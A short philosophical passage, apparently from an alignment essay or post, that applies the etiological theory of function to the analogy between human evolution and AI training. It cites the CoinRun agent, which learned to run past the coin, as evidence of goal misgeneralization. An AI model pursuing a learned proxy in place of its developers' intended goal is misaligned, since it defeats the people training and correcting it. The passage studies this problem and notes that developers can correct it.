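On the etiological account, no part of a human being ever had the function of maximising fitness. Selection kept the heart because it pumped blood and a taste for sugar because it led to food, so people who ignore their genetic fitness aren't malfunctioning. Training should likewise produce parts whose functions are the particular things that earned reward, and those things can stop earning reward when circumstances change. The CoinRun agent is better evidence of this than human history, because it was a single network with fixed weights that ran past the coin, so Pope's point about two training runs doesn't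 apply to it. But developers who notice such a problem can vary the training levels, and nobody was there to make a similar correction to human evolution.
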